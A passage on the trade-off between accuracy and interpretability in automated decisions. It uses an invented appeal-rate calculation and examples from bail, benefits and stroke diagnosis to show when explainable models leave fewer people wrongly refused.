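A less accurate model can leave fewer people wrongly refused if its explanations help enough of them appeal. In an invented example, 1,000 people deserve a benefit. A black box wrongly refuses 50 of them, and an interpretable model wrongly refuses 70. The black box gives no reasons, and 10% of the people it wrongly refuses win an appeal, which leaves 45 without the benefit. If the interpretable model's reasons help 40% of the people it wrongly refuses win, 42 are left without it. The interpretable model gives the better final result only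 if more than about 36% win.

The calculation leaves out the cost of appeals, the harm from delay, and differences in people's ability to appeal. If people with more education or free time win most of the appeals, the interpretable model could reduce the total number of people wrongly refused but increase the number among those who most need help. But one appeal may also reveal a fault that affects thousands of cases, and correcting it would help people who never complained.

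The value of an appeal also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A court can release a defendant it wrongly refused bail, though it cannot give back the days in jail. A successful complaint about a missed stroke usually comes too late to help the patient. Patients therefore have a reason to put more weight on getting the decision right the first time, as most of the jurors did.

People can sometimes contest a decision even when the model behind it is complex. A defendant who can see the information a risk tool used may notice that it includes another person's conviction, and staff can correct the entry and run the tool again. But a defendant may accept that the entries are correct and object to counting a factor such as a parent's criminal record. The court then needs to know whether and how that factor affected the score. A short scoring rule shows this directly. With a black box,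 someone has to work it out by testing the model or using a post hoc explanation, and the defendant needs a way to challenge that answer too.
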